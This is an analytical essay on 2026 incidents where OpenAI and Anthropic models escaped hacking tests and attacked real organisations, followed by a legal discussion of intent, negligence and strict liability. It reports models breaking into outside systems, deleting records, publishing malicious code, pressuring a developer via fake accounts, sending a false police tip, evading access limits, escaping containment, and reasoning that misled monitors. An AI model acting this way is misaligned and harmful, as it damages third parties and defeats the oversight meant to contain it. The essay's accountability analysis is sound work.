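On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release while it strengthened its research systems. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. Another reason for caution was early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking ability.

The pause came at a bad time commercially. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Anthropic had just said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its own safeguards. Liu's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026) reports that OpenAI's operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion in the second quarter and that investors were disappointed with its revenue. Slowing down then risked losing money, which makes OpenAI's safety concern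 look more sincere. But Liu also reports that some internet users suspect a laboratory could present a disappointing training run as a safety pause, and outsiders can't easily tell the difference.

In late September OpenAI paused training again. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the pause came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again in future. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the decision to an incident on 20 September, when an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment and OpenAI's kill switch failed.

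Both pauses are evidence that OpenAI will accept losses once it recognises a danger. They are weaker evidence about its attitude before the attack, because state prosecutors, lawmakers and the press were watching by the time of the pauses. In June, without that scrutiny, staff let a test run even though stopping it would have had almost no downside. The most likely explanation is that they didn't see the danger, which fits a sincere company with poor procedures better than one that didn't care.

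The September escape is harder to excuse than the one in May. By September, OpenAI had published a detailed account of how its containment had failed and what it would do about it, so it could no longer say that a breakout had surprised it. It had warned that some of the work was unfinished, and it may have needed more than a few weeks to rebuild its systems. If so, it should have kept the riskiest training on hold until it had a working shutdown mechanism.

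## Anthropic's test incidents: a contractor's error and a revised explanation

Two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its hacking tests for similar incidents. It found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, the earliest in April, and that nobody at Anthropic had noticed. Over the next six weeks the company revised its explanation twice, each time to its disadvantage. The case is therefore useful for examining what disclosure shows about a developer's good faith.

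### What Anthropic found in July

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Irregular, the security firm that also assessed Kimi K3, built the exercises that went wrong. Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but Irregular's environments had a live connection. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had used that connection to attack a real organisation.

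Four of the six runs hit the same company, which shared a name with the fictional target. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic called this the most serious harm. It added only in September that the model had also deleted records. In another run, Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public registry. The software stayed there for up to an hour and ran on 15 outside systems, and the model reached a security company's live database through one of them. In the last run, an unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application.

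Anthropic moved quickly once it began the review on 23 July, and it stopped all its hacking tests that day. It had identified the three incidents by 24 July, and it notified Irregular and contacted the organisations on 27 July. When it published its report on 30 July, it had still not reached one of them. The other two had not noticed the intrusions.

However, the review missed an incident because the AI agent Anthropic used to find the relevant records overlooked some of them. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. Anthropic's models had therefore been getting out of tests for about six months before anyone at the company looked. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This search found no other cases as serious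 as the four already known.

### Irregular's share and Anthropic's

Anthropic blames the open connection on a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, and also calls it a "misconfiguration" that neither firm knew about. The first would mean the firms communicated badly about whether the environment should be online, and the second that someone at Irregular set up the network wrongly. The July report doesn't explain which it was, and it is only Anthropic's account of a mistake that both firms made. Irregular began its own investigation.

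On either reading, Irregular is partly at fault. It built the environments for all four incidents and chose the fictional company name that matched a real website, which a quick search would have shown.

Anthropic bears more responsibility than the word "misunderstanding" suggests. It wrote the prompts, which incorrectly stated that the models had no internet access and didn't specify which systems were off limits. It had switched off the hacking classifiers, as is normal for such tests, but did not replace them with live monitoring. The runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, which would have given a monitor plenty of time to raise an alarm. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

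If a zoo hires a firm to build a tiger enclosure and the firm leaves a gate open, the firm has done its job badly, but the zoo should have checked the gate before letting the tiger in. Both would also be responsible under Floridi's rule about the Dutch cyclists. Anthropic and its contractor could each easily have checked whether a test machine could reach the internet, so both are fully answerable to the organisations that Claude attacked.

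Anthropic deserves more of the blame, because it knew more about the danger. In April it had said publicly that Mythos Preview was too good at hacking to sell. The same month it began a company-wide effort to harden its own security and moved roughly 150 product engineers onto that and related work. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had protected its own network against its models but left a contractor to contain them in tests where their safeguards were off. The company maintains that its internal security "was not a contributing factor". That is true of its own network, but the way it supervised Irregular did contribute.

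This looks like negligence. There is no sign that anyone at Anthropic knew the environments were online, whereas OpenAI's staff had seen their agents get out before the attack on Hugging Face.

One decent defence of Anthropic is that careful people elsewhere were making similar mistakes. The UK government's AISI deliberately left internet access on when it tested Mythos 5, which was its normal practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which it used fake accounts to press a developer to approve malicious code. A government institute has no product to rush to market, so its misjudgement suggests that testers in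 general underestimated the risk. That makes Anthropic's carelessness less unusual, but it hardly excuses failing to check a connection that was supposed to be closed.

Under Anthropic's new rules, partners should verify the network before every evaluation, monitor each run live, state in the prompt what the model may attack, and confirm that each exercise has a solution. Anthropic hadn't been requiring these steps. The research model's exercise became impossible when its assigned machine shut down automatically, and the model then went looking for other targets. Many of the tasks that OpenAI's agents cheated on were probably impossible too.

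### Blameless review

Anthropic wrote that, "consistent with a blameless postmortem culture", it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". A postmortem is a review held after a failure. In a blameless postmortem, reviewers assume that people acted sensibly given what they knew, and ask what made the mistake easy to make and hard to notice. Software companies borrowed the practice largely from aviation and medicine.

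Suppose an engineer at Irregular ticked the wrong box in a network menu. Reviewers looking for someone to blame will find the engineer, and his employer may dismiss him, but another engineer could then make the same mistake. Reviewers who don't assign blame will ask why one box was enough to connect a hacking model to the internet, and why no alarm went off for a day. They will probably learn more, because the engineer knows best what happened and has less reason to hide it if he won't be blamed.

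The practice seems to have helped Anthropic be candid about causes. In August the company disclosed that its human reviewers had sometimes wrongly dismissed automated warnings about faulty training exercises. Employees who expected punishment would have had good reason to hide these mistakes.

But blameless review protects employees from their employer, and it doesn't settle what a company owes to the people it harmed. Anthropic promised to make repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone," which it can do without conceding how much of the responsibility was its own. In aviation, investigators can leave blame aside partly because regulators and courts can still assign it. Anthropic was investigating itself, and nobody else was yet in a position to assign blame if it didn't. Anthropic doesn't explain in its reports who decided that contractors' tests could run without live monitoring,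 or whether anyone objected.

The July report wasn't consistently blameless either. It ended with a list of ways in which Anthropic's incidents differed from OpenAI's. Nearly all the differences flattered Anthropic, and such a list is of little use for finding causes.

### From a faulty connection to faulty reasoning

In July Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a model during a test, and an alignment failure is a model acting against its developer's intentions. By this account, the models attacked real companies because Anthropic had told them everything was simulated. The company also found it reassuring that the research model, the newest of the three, stopped when it recognised its target was real.

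On 31 August Anthropic conceded that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", meaning the configuration of the test environment. It also reported preliminary findings of two faults in the models. On 9 September Anthropic published a much longer analysis, disclosed the January incident and withdrew its July explanation. It now said the models showed "biased reasoning", interpreting the evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and "recklessness", pursuing a task even when this could do harm. It regretted relying on Claude's stated beliefs.

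The best evidence for biased reasoning comes from an experiment on the Mythos 5 run. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output the model had received during the run, one at a time, and asked whether it came from a real system. In 79% of cases, the copies answered that it probably did. During the run itself, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in its written reasoning for only 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise a real system but rarely did so during the attack.

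The researchers also restarted the run just before the model committed to its plan, and made it more obvious that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of them, about as often as before. It gave up its original route only when told outright that the machine was on the public internet.

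Later experiments cast doubt on two reassuring claims in the July report. When researchers restarted the research model's run from the point where it had recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns, so its good behaviour in the original run may have been luck. Anthropic had also thought in July that a prompt stating clearly what was off limits would probably have kept Claude off the internet. In the later experiments, a reminder of the limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns if it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier. These reminders arrived when the model was already misbehaving, so a clear prompt at the start might work better, but it would still be a weak safeguard to rely on for 34 hours.

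Anthropic openly acknowledges that these methods have limits. Other AI models graded most of the results, and a model resuming halfway through an attack may continue simply because it has already begun. Still, AISI's tests support the revised explanation, because Mythos 5 also misbehaved in those tests, where its internet access was intentional.

The difference mattered commercially because Anthropic could fix a fault in Irregular's network without touching its products, while a fault in Mythos 5 would also concern Fable 5, the public version of the same model. Anthropic says Fable's classifiers would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. It also reports improvement in newer models. In a simulated exercise designed to provoke bad behaviour, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. According to XenoSpectrum,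 AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether such improvements come from better training or from the newer models' awareness of being tested.

First explanations also tend to persist. The Next Web's story on the September findings, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, still said of the false assurance about internet access that "the model believed it", which was roughly the claim Anthropic had just withdrawn.

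### A reckless model and a reckless company

When Anthropic calls a model reckless, it is describing how the model tends to behave. A company is reckless only if it knowingly takes an unjustified risk, and its model's behaviour can't prove that it did. If a zoo's tiger is unusually aggressive, the zookeeper's fault depends on what he had seen the tiger do and how he responded.

Anthropic had already reported milder misbehaviour, such as Mythos Preview sometimes searching for users' credentials without permission and Fable 5 reasoning its way into price-fixing in a simulated business. But it had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether the setting was real. Its checks before release gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

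Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. It trained one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible and stopping. For the other, it left these exercises out and penalised unnecessary questions to the user. The second version scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Employees found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it.

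Anthropic now thinks that removing the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. At the time, it had little evidence that they helped and some weak evidence that they made the model lazy. Someone who knew only that could reasonably have made the same choice, so "reckless" seems too strong. But Anthropic noticed that removing them might make the model less safe, and it accepted that risk to make the product more pleasant, in a model it considered too dangerous to sell without safeguards. It should at least have run the comparison again before deciding. Anthropic writes that it won't accept such compromises in more powerful models.

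### What a correction proves

Anthropic's critics can say that the July account was self-serving, and its defenders can say that only an honest company would have corrected it. How much the correction proves depends on whether Anthropic could have avoided making it. Let G be the hypothesis that the company sincerely wants the truth known, and R the hypothesis that it mainly protects its reputation. Then

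odds of G over R after the correction = odds before × P(correction given G) / P(correction given R)

Such a correction can be strong or weak evidence of a company's sincerity, depending on whether outsiders could have found the error themselves. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a sincere company would publish the correction 80% of the time. If outsiders had no way to find the error, a company that cared only about its reputation might publish it 10% of the time, so publication would multiply the odds of sincerity by eight. If an outside investigator were about to read the records, the company that cared only about its reputation might publish it 60% of the time, because correcting itself looks better than being corrected by someone else. Publication would then raise the odds of sincerity by only a third.

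By September Anthropic was closer to the second setting. AISI had published its own account of Mythos 5's misbehaviour on 4 August, and METR was about to get the transcripts and would probably have found the January incident and questioned the July explanation. The technology firm noze, in *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*, praises Anthropic for publishing a result that contradicted its earlier one, and thinks the preparation for METR was the part of the process that worked best. Both points seem right, though the second makes the publication somewhat less praiseworthy.

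Other things Anthropic did are better evidence of good faith. It was already discussing a review with METR in July, before it changed its explanation, and so helped create the pressure it later faced. It volunteered the information about the two versions of Mythos 5, which outsiders would have had trouble discovering. It also disclosed the first three incidents, although the victims it had contacted knew nothing about them. *Edition 14* (Hakan, 2026) recounts how an outsider identified the malicious package the model had uploaded, but the outsider apparently did so in early August, after Anthropic had revealed that the package existed.

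None of this makes the July account fair. Anthropic had a commercial interest in blaming the test environment, and it favoured that explanation where the evidence was mixed. Yet it disclosed in the same report that Opus 4.7 kept attacking after recognising a real company, and that Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". A company trying to deceive would have left these facts out. More likely, people in a hurry preferred the explanation that made their product look better, a fault similar to the one they later found in the model. Sincere people often do this, which is a good reason to have someone else check a developer's first explanation before accepting it.

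### The October disclosures

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported further, smaller incidents. Claude had run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web access. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and didn't name the organisations, partly at their request, so outsiders mostly have to rely on its account.

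The exception is the Philadelphia police, who gave their own account. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages on 18 July. It found a police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the message: "I may have information regarding this case." The site marked the tip as spam, and no detective saw it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

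Their complaint covers both how long a company takes to notice an incident, which mostly reflects how careful it is, and how long it then takes to tell people, which mostly reflects how candid it is.

| Incident in 2026 | Happened | Company noticed | Told those affected | Told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic: three organisations | from April | 23–24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
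| Anthropic: fourth incident | January | August | by 9 September | 9 September |
| Anthropic: false police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

Anthropic was much slower than OpenAI to notice its incidents, though OpenAI noticed only because its agents had also attacked OpenAI itself. Both companies usually told the victims within days of finding out. Of the cases with known dates, Anthropic was least candid about the police tip, which it took nine days to report, compared with three in July. It shut down the automated process responsible and presumably wanted to establish what else had happened. But it could not tell that the tip had gone to spam, and for all it knew a detective was following it up, so it could and should have phoned on the first day.

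The other 72 days are a failure of monitoring. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts, reported on 9 September, did not bring the tip to the company's attention. Perhaps the scan didn't cover that process, or perhaps the tip seemed minor beside a break-in. More worryingly, any scan that uses Claude to search for Claude's misbehaviour may miss the cases in which the model's excuses are most convincing. Anthropic found that one of its existing monitors would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

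After the October findings, Anthropic turned off live internet access in all its internal testing until it had confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This precaution was sensible and inconvenient, but it would have been more impressive in July, when the company already knew that its models could do damage through an unmonitored connection.

### METR's investigation

Anthropic announced on 9 September that it had signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of the four incidents. The initial term was eight weeks, which both sides could extend. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December, more than four months after the first disclosure. By comparison, Wijk and colleagues published their report on OpenAI's agents five weeks after OpenAI admitted its role.

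The investigation at Anthropic is slower but may prove better than the one at OpenAI, whose reviewers could examine only a narrow period and had no mandate to judge the staff's decisions. Anthropic has promised METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and has allowed its employees to share confidential information. That could let METR establish what the "misunderstanding" with Irregular was and who was supposed to check the connection.

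How much of this the public learns will depend on the terms of publication, which have varied in METR's other work on Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's own document. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators had much deeper access, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. It said it made the redactions to withhold information that could speed up its competitors. That would be a poor reason to withhold who was meant to check whether a test machine was online, though it is a plausible reason to withhold research results.

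## What the law counts as intent and as carelessness

OpenAI and Anthropic both look careless in the tests that went wrong in 2026, but neither seems to have wanted its models to attack anyone. Most hacking offences require intent, so victims of carelessness usually have to sue rather than rely on a prosecution. Two older cases of deliberate wrongdoing show what evidence of intent looks like.

### WormGPT and Volkswagen

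WormGPT was a chatbot that its maker sold on a hacking forum in 2023. He built it on GPT-J, a free language model, and advertised it as an alternative to ChatGPT that let people do "all sorts of illegal stuff". When the security company SlashNext asked it for an email pressing an accounts manager to pay a fraudulent invoice, it wrote a persuasive one. The maker later protested that the tool was merely uncensored and that he had blocked some subjects.

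The best evidence of his intent is the advertisement. GPT-J was an ordinary model that researchers used for harmless purposes, so its abilities don't show what he intended. But the maker offered his version on a hacking forum, gave crime as the reason to buy it, and sold subscriptions on that basis. Even if he wanted only the money, he was selling help with crime. Krook (2026) explains in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that, under English law, someone who intentionally helps or encourages a crime can be guilty of it as if they had committed it themselves.

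Volkswagen hid its diesel cars' true emissions with software that recognised an official test, partly by detecting that the steering wheel stayed still, as it does when a car runs on a laboratory's rollers. The software turned the pollution controls up during a test and down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. The company pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. It admitted that its engineers had designed the software after realising they could not build a diesel engine that would both meet the American rules and sell well. Employees then gave regulators false explanations for the poor results on the road, and some destroyed documents.

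Here the instructions were in the product. There is no honest reason for a car's pollution controls to depend on whether anyone is testing it. Volkswagen profited by selling over half a million of these cars in the United States, many as "clean" diesels. Strictly speaking, it intended the deception. That didn't require anyone there to want dirtier air, but the engineers knew that the cars would cause it.

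Concealment is less reliable evidence of intent than these cases might suggest. WormGPT's maker advertised openly, and careless companies hide their mistakes out of embarrassment. Volkswagen's concealment was unusually strong evidence because the engineers built it into the cars before anyone asked questions. Nothing comparable has emerged about the 2026 testing incidents, and neither company told its models to attack outsiders or stood to gain from the attacks.

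### A hacking law written for people

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, a note from the law firm Ballard Spahr, point out that Congress wrote its mental requirements with human beings in mind. The requirements vary by clause, and several clauses treat the break-in and the resulting damage separately:

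| Offence | State of mind about the act | State of mind about the result |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information, (a)(2) | Intentional access without authorisation | None required |
| Fraud, (a)(4) | Knowing access without authorisation | Intent to defraud |
| Sending harmful code, (a)(5)(A) | Knowing transmission | Intentional damage |
| Reckless damage, (a)(5)(B) | Intentional access without authorisation | Recklessness |
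| Other damage, (a)(5)(C) | Intentional access without authorisation | None required |

Each offence requires a person to have deliberately done something to a computer, so Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, doubts that the Act fits the testing incidents. He told the Associated Press that calling them intentional would be "a pretty big stretch" (Tucker, 2026, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*). There is no sign that the companies directed their agents to enter anyone else's network. Even if an agent in some sense meant to break in, Raj thinks it would be hard to attribute that intention to the company.

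Michael Zweiback, who used to run the cybercrime section of the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, is less doubtful. He told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly, and that prosecutors would have to decide whether to make an example of one. Cohen and colleagues identify (a)(5)(B) as the most likely clause. A prosecutor could argue that a company recklessly disregards a known risk if it tells a highly capable model to exploit software, switches off the model's safeguards and leaves it a way to reach the internet.

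Clause (a)(5)(B) is hard to apply to AI developers because it requires intentional access, even though recklessness is enough for the damage. It fits a burglar who climbs through a window on purpose and carelessly breaks a vase. OpenAI and Anthropic are much more like a dog owner who carelessly leaves the gate open, and the clause does not obviously cover that owner, even if the dog then breaks a vase next door.

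Cohen and colleagues cite two cases in which courts took a broader view, but neither closes this gap, because both defendants meant to reach the computers and failed to foresee only the effects. In 1991 an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, who had written a worm to enter other people's computers but had not expected it to do so much damage. In the other case, a court let a claim proceed against Porsche over a remote software update that the company had deliberately sent to its customers' cars and that had unintended effects on a car. As of August 2026, when Cohen and colleagues wrote, no court had applied the Act to a frontier AI model.

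British law has a similar gap. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* notes that the basic offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires a person to intend to secure unauthorised access, and no one appears to have intended that in this case.

American companies can be criminally liable for crimes their employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for the company's benefit. If OpenAI had given the same tests to human contractors and they had broken into Hugging Face to get a better score, prosecutors could have charged the contractors and perhaps the company too. A model is not a legal person, so it can't commit a crime that prosecutors could attribute to its developer. As the law stands, a company may therefore run less criminal risk by giving dangerous work to AI agents than by giving it to people.

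Prosecutors can answer a claim of ignorance by proving wilful blindness, which American courts treat as knowledge. It means that a person believed something was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. A manager who suspects that agents are getting online, and tells staff not to look, can't use the defence that nobody told them. Failing to pass on a warning isn't enough to prove wilful blindness. In 1987 an appeals court allowed a jury to treat a bank as knowing everything its employees collectively knew. But combining what employees knew can't establish that a company intended something, because at least one person must have formed that intention.

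Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce a model's safeguards, including who approved it and what containment they relied on. They think such a record can be an effective defence against a charge of recklessness. It helps only if the decision was reasonable, because it can also prove that the company saw the risk and recklessly went ahead, as a note saying "the network may be open, proceed anyway" would.

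Federal prosecution of developers looks unlikely for now. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. But the FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who create models to commit crimes, and that it couldn't punish people who lawfully made something that a criminal then altered. By that standard, the FBI should pursue WormGPT's maker but probably not Moonshot. The standard offers little guidance on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models were dangerous without being altered by a criminal.

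### Do design choices prove intent?

The programmer Edaqa Mortoray thinks the companies are getting away with a crime. Mortoray (2026), in *Why aren't AI companies being charged for hacking?*, argues that they intended the hacking and are hiding behind their models' unpredictability. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A company chooses its model's training material, the answers that training rewards, the tools and internet access the model gets, and the settings that limit it.
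2. These choices show what the company wants the model to do. Developers claim to exclude material about weapons, for example, so what they leave in is also a choice.
3. The companies involved all advertise models for security work, which includes finding ways to break into systems.
4. Intent carries over between targets. Someone who tries to hack one system and ends up in another still intended to hack.
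5. The companies therefore had the intent that a hacking offence requires.

The first three steps are largely right, and they are a useful answer to anyone who treats a model's behaviour as outside its developer's control. But they exaggerate how much control a developer has. Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's later training, and the model could still write exploits for most of the tasks it was tested on. Still, a company that trains and sells a model for security work can't say it never wanted the model to be able to break into computer systems.

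The argument goes wrong when it treats intent to build a skill as intent for its unauthorised use. Floridi's reasoning implies that a company can intend to build a skill without intending every harm it later causes. A professional penetration tester and an intruder may type the same commands, but only the tester has the owner's permission.

In the fourth step, OpenAI did more than build a skill, because it told its agents to attack particular machines. This still doesn't supply what is missing. OpenAI was entitled to attack those machines, so it had no unlawful intent that could carry over to Hugging Face. Similarly, if a demolition firm is knocking down its client's house and the crane falls on the house next door, the firm hasn't intended to destroy the neighbour's house merely because it intended to destroy the client's.

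Mortoray also says the break-ins were a foreseeable result of design choices. Foreseeability is the test for negligence, and intent requires much more. If a defendant did not want a result, English courts let a jury infer intent only if the result was virtually certain and the defendant knew it. Even OpenAI's restart of its tests in July does not meet that standard, because there is no evidence that whoever approved it was sure another escape would happen.

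Design can still be good evidence of intent, as the Volkswagen case shows. Investigators could read Volkswagen's code and see what it was for, but nobody can read a model's parameters that way. The nearest equivalent is the list of its training exercises and what each one rewarded. If a developer gave higher scores for reaching machines outside the assigned target, and kept doing so after staff noticed, it would be hard to believe that the developer wanted its models to stay within bounds. Outsiders can't prove intent or rule it out without the training records, so Mortoray is right to demand a detailed account of how a company built its model. Mortoray also complains that European law requires only a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training material.

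Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, develop a more cautious version of the same idea. They would have courts treat how a system operates as evidence about the people behind it. Courts would look at the system's goals to assess those people's intent, at its ability to predict consequences to assess their foresight, and at its safety features to assess their care. In the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI instructed its agents to use only one specified vulnerability per task, which by this method is evidence against intent, but it ran them without live monitoring, which is evidence of carelessness. A weakness of the method is that models can acquire goals nobody gave them, so an agent's persistent attempts to cheat may reflect a fault in its training rather than anyone's intent.

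### Working out how much care is due

Negligence is easier to prove because it doesn't depend on what anyone wanted. According to Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, legal experts expect most civil suits over rogue agents to turn on whether the developer failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. The usual way to decide which precautions a developer owed comes from an American case of 1947 about a barge. The barge broke loose in New York harbour while the man in charge of it was ashore, and it sank. Judge Learned Hand held that whether its owner should have kept someone aboard depended on three quantities: the burden B of the precaution, the probability P of the accident and the loss L if it happened. Failing to take the precaution is negligent when

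B < P × L

P should be the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability of harm, since few precautions eliminate a risk. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the economist's version, in which a developer should keep adding precautions until the next one costs as much as the harm it would prevent.

Suppose a developer is about to run hacking tests on a network that a contractor built. All the figures here are invented. Having two engineers confirm that the network is closed costs $20,000, including the delay. If the model gets out and breaks into a company, the damage averages $10 million. The check would reduce the chance of this by 1 in 200. Then

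P × L = 0.005 × $10,000,000 = $50,000

This is more than the $20,000 cost of the check, so skipping it was negligent. But if the developer's lawyers persuade the court that the probability of harm was only 1 in 2,000, because the contractor was reputable and nothing had gone wrong before, then P × L is $5,000 and skipping the check was reasonable. Skipping it is negligent only if the probability was above B ÷ L, which is 1 in 500. Even if the two sides agree on the facts and the dollar amounts, the case will still depend on a probability that nobody measured at the time.

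The probability of harm, P, depends on whether a developer counts one run or all the runs that a precaution protects. Anthropic's own records include six runs out of 141,006 in which a model attacked a real organisation, or about 1 in 23,500. If each attack caused a $10 million loss, the expected loss from a single run would be about $425, too little to justify a $20,000 check. But one check protects every run on the same network. If 1,000 runs share the network and each carries the same independent risk, the chance of at least one attack is about 4% and the expected loss is over $400,000. Anthropic's runs weren't independent, since four of the six hit the same company, but the example shows that a developer who considers one run at a time will badly underestimate what a check is worth.

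Anthropic knew this rate only afterwards, and a court has to ask what a reasonable developer would have estimated beforehand. Earlier warnings raise that estimate. OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet in May, so by July the company could not plausibly have put the chance of another escape at 1 in 2,000. The incidents also raise the probability (P) that other developers should assign to such an event. A developer that leaves a test network unchecked in 2027 will find it very hard to argue that the result was unforeseeable.

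Hand also dealt with the defence that everyone else was doing the same. In 1932 he decided a case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs had them, but Hand still found the owners at fault, because radios were cheap and a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Common practice is evidence of what is reasonable, but it isn't conclusive. This weakens the excuse that a British government institute also tested Anthropic's model with too little containment.

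American courts generally don't allow a claimant to prove negligence by pointing to repairs the defendant made after the harm. Otherwise, a company would have a reason to leave the danger in place until the trial was over. An observer can learn something from OpenAI's new rule for pausing suspicious tests and Anthropic's new checks on contractors, but they are of limited use to someone suing.

### Paying without fault

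Some legal scholars and campaigners would avoid the argument over P by using strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts have long applied this rule to blasting and other unusually dangerous activities. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, proposes a bill to extend it to the largest AI models in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and applies only to catastrophes, defined as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer that publishes a model's weights would remain strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by copies and altered versions.

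The institute's best argument is that negligence is hard for a victim to prove. The victim has to show what the developer knew and which precautions it skipped, but the company holds the records. Hugging Face would have struggled to learn of the warnings in May and June if OpenAI hadn't published them. Strict liability removes this obstacle. In theory it also leads to the same precautions as a perfectly informed negligence rule, because a developer that must pay L regardless of fault will spend B whenever B is less than P × L. But under strict liability the developer estimates P, and it knows far more about its models than a court does. It also has to consider whether a dangerous test is worth running at all, while a court applying negligence mostly considers how carefully the company ran it.

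Critics usually object that strict liability would discourage innovation. The Institute for Law & AI answers that the rule only makes developers pay for harm they cause. That answer is good when a developer collects most of the benefit its model creates, but weaker for open-weight models. Moonshot earns little or nothing when a hospital downloads Kimi to check its own software, yet it would have to pay if another copy brought down a power grid. A developer in that position might stop publishing models whose benefits outweigh their harms.

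Trout considers a different problem, that a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk of causing $500 billion in damage. Eliminating that risk is worth $500 million to society but only $50 million to the company, which would go bankrupt after paying the first $50 billion. Strict liability's incentive therefore falls furthest short for the largest disasters, which are the ones the Future of Life Institute is most worried about. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, favours combining no-fault liability with compulsory insurance for catastrophes, ideally from a mutual insurer that would monitor its members. Insurance can also make companies less careful, since somebody else pays, so the effect on safety depends heavily on how well the insurer monitors them.

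Under negligence law, a company can often survive admitting that an incident happened, but explaining why it happened gives claimants evidence of carelessness. Under strict liability, claimants don't need that evidence, so the admission alone is expensive and the explanation adds little to what the company owes. Anthropic told two organisations about intrusions they had not noticed. If strict liability had covered such small incidents, Anthropic would have been volunteering to pay those organisations, and a less honest company would have kept quiet. Any such rule would therefore need penalties for hiding incidents.

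Product liability lies between negligence and strict liability. To recover for harm from a product, the victim must show that it was defective but doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) pleads both strict product liability and negligence. Defectiveness is hard to define for a language model, however, and attempts to define it tend to consider how careful the developer was. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) lists the adequacy of the developer's controls, security protocols and testing before deployment among the relevant factors.

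### Where good faith is written into law

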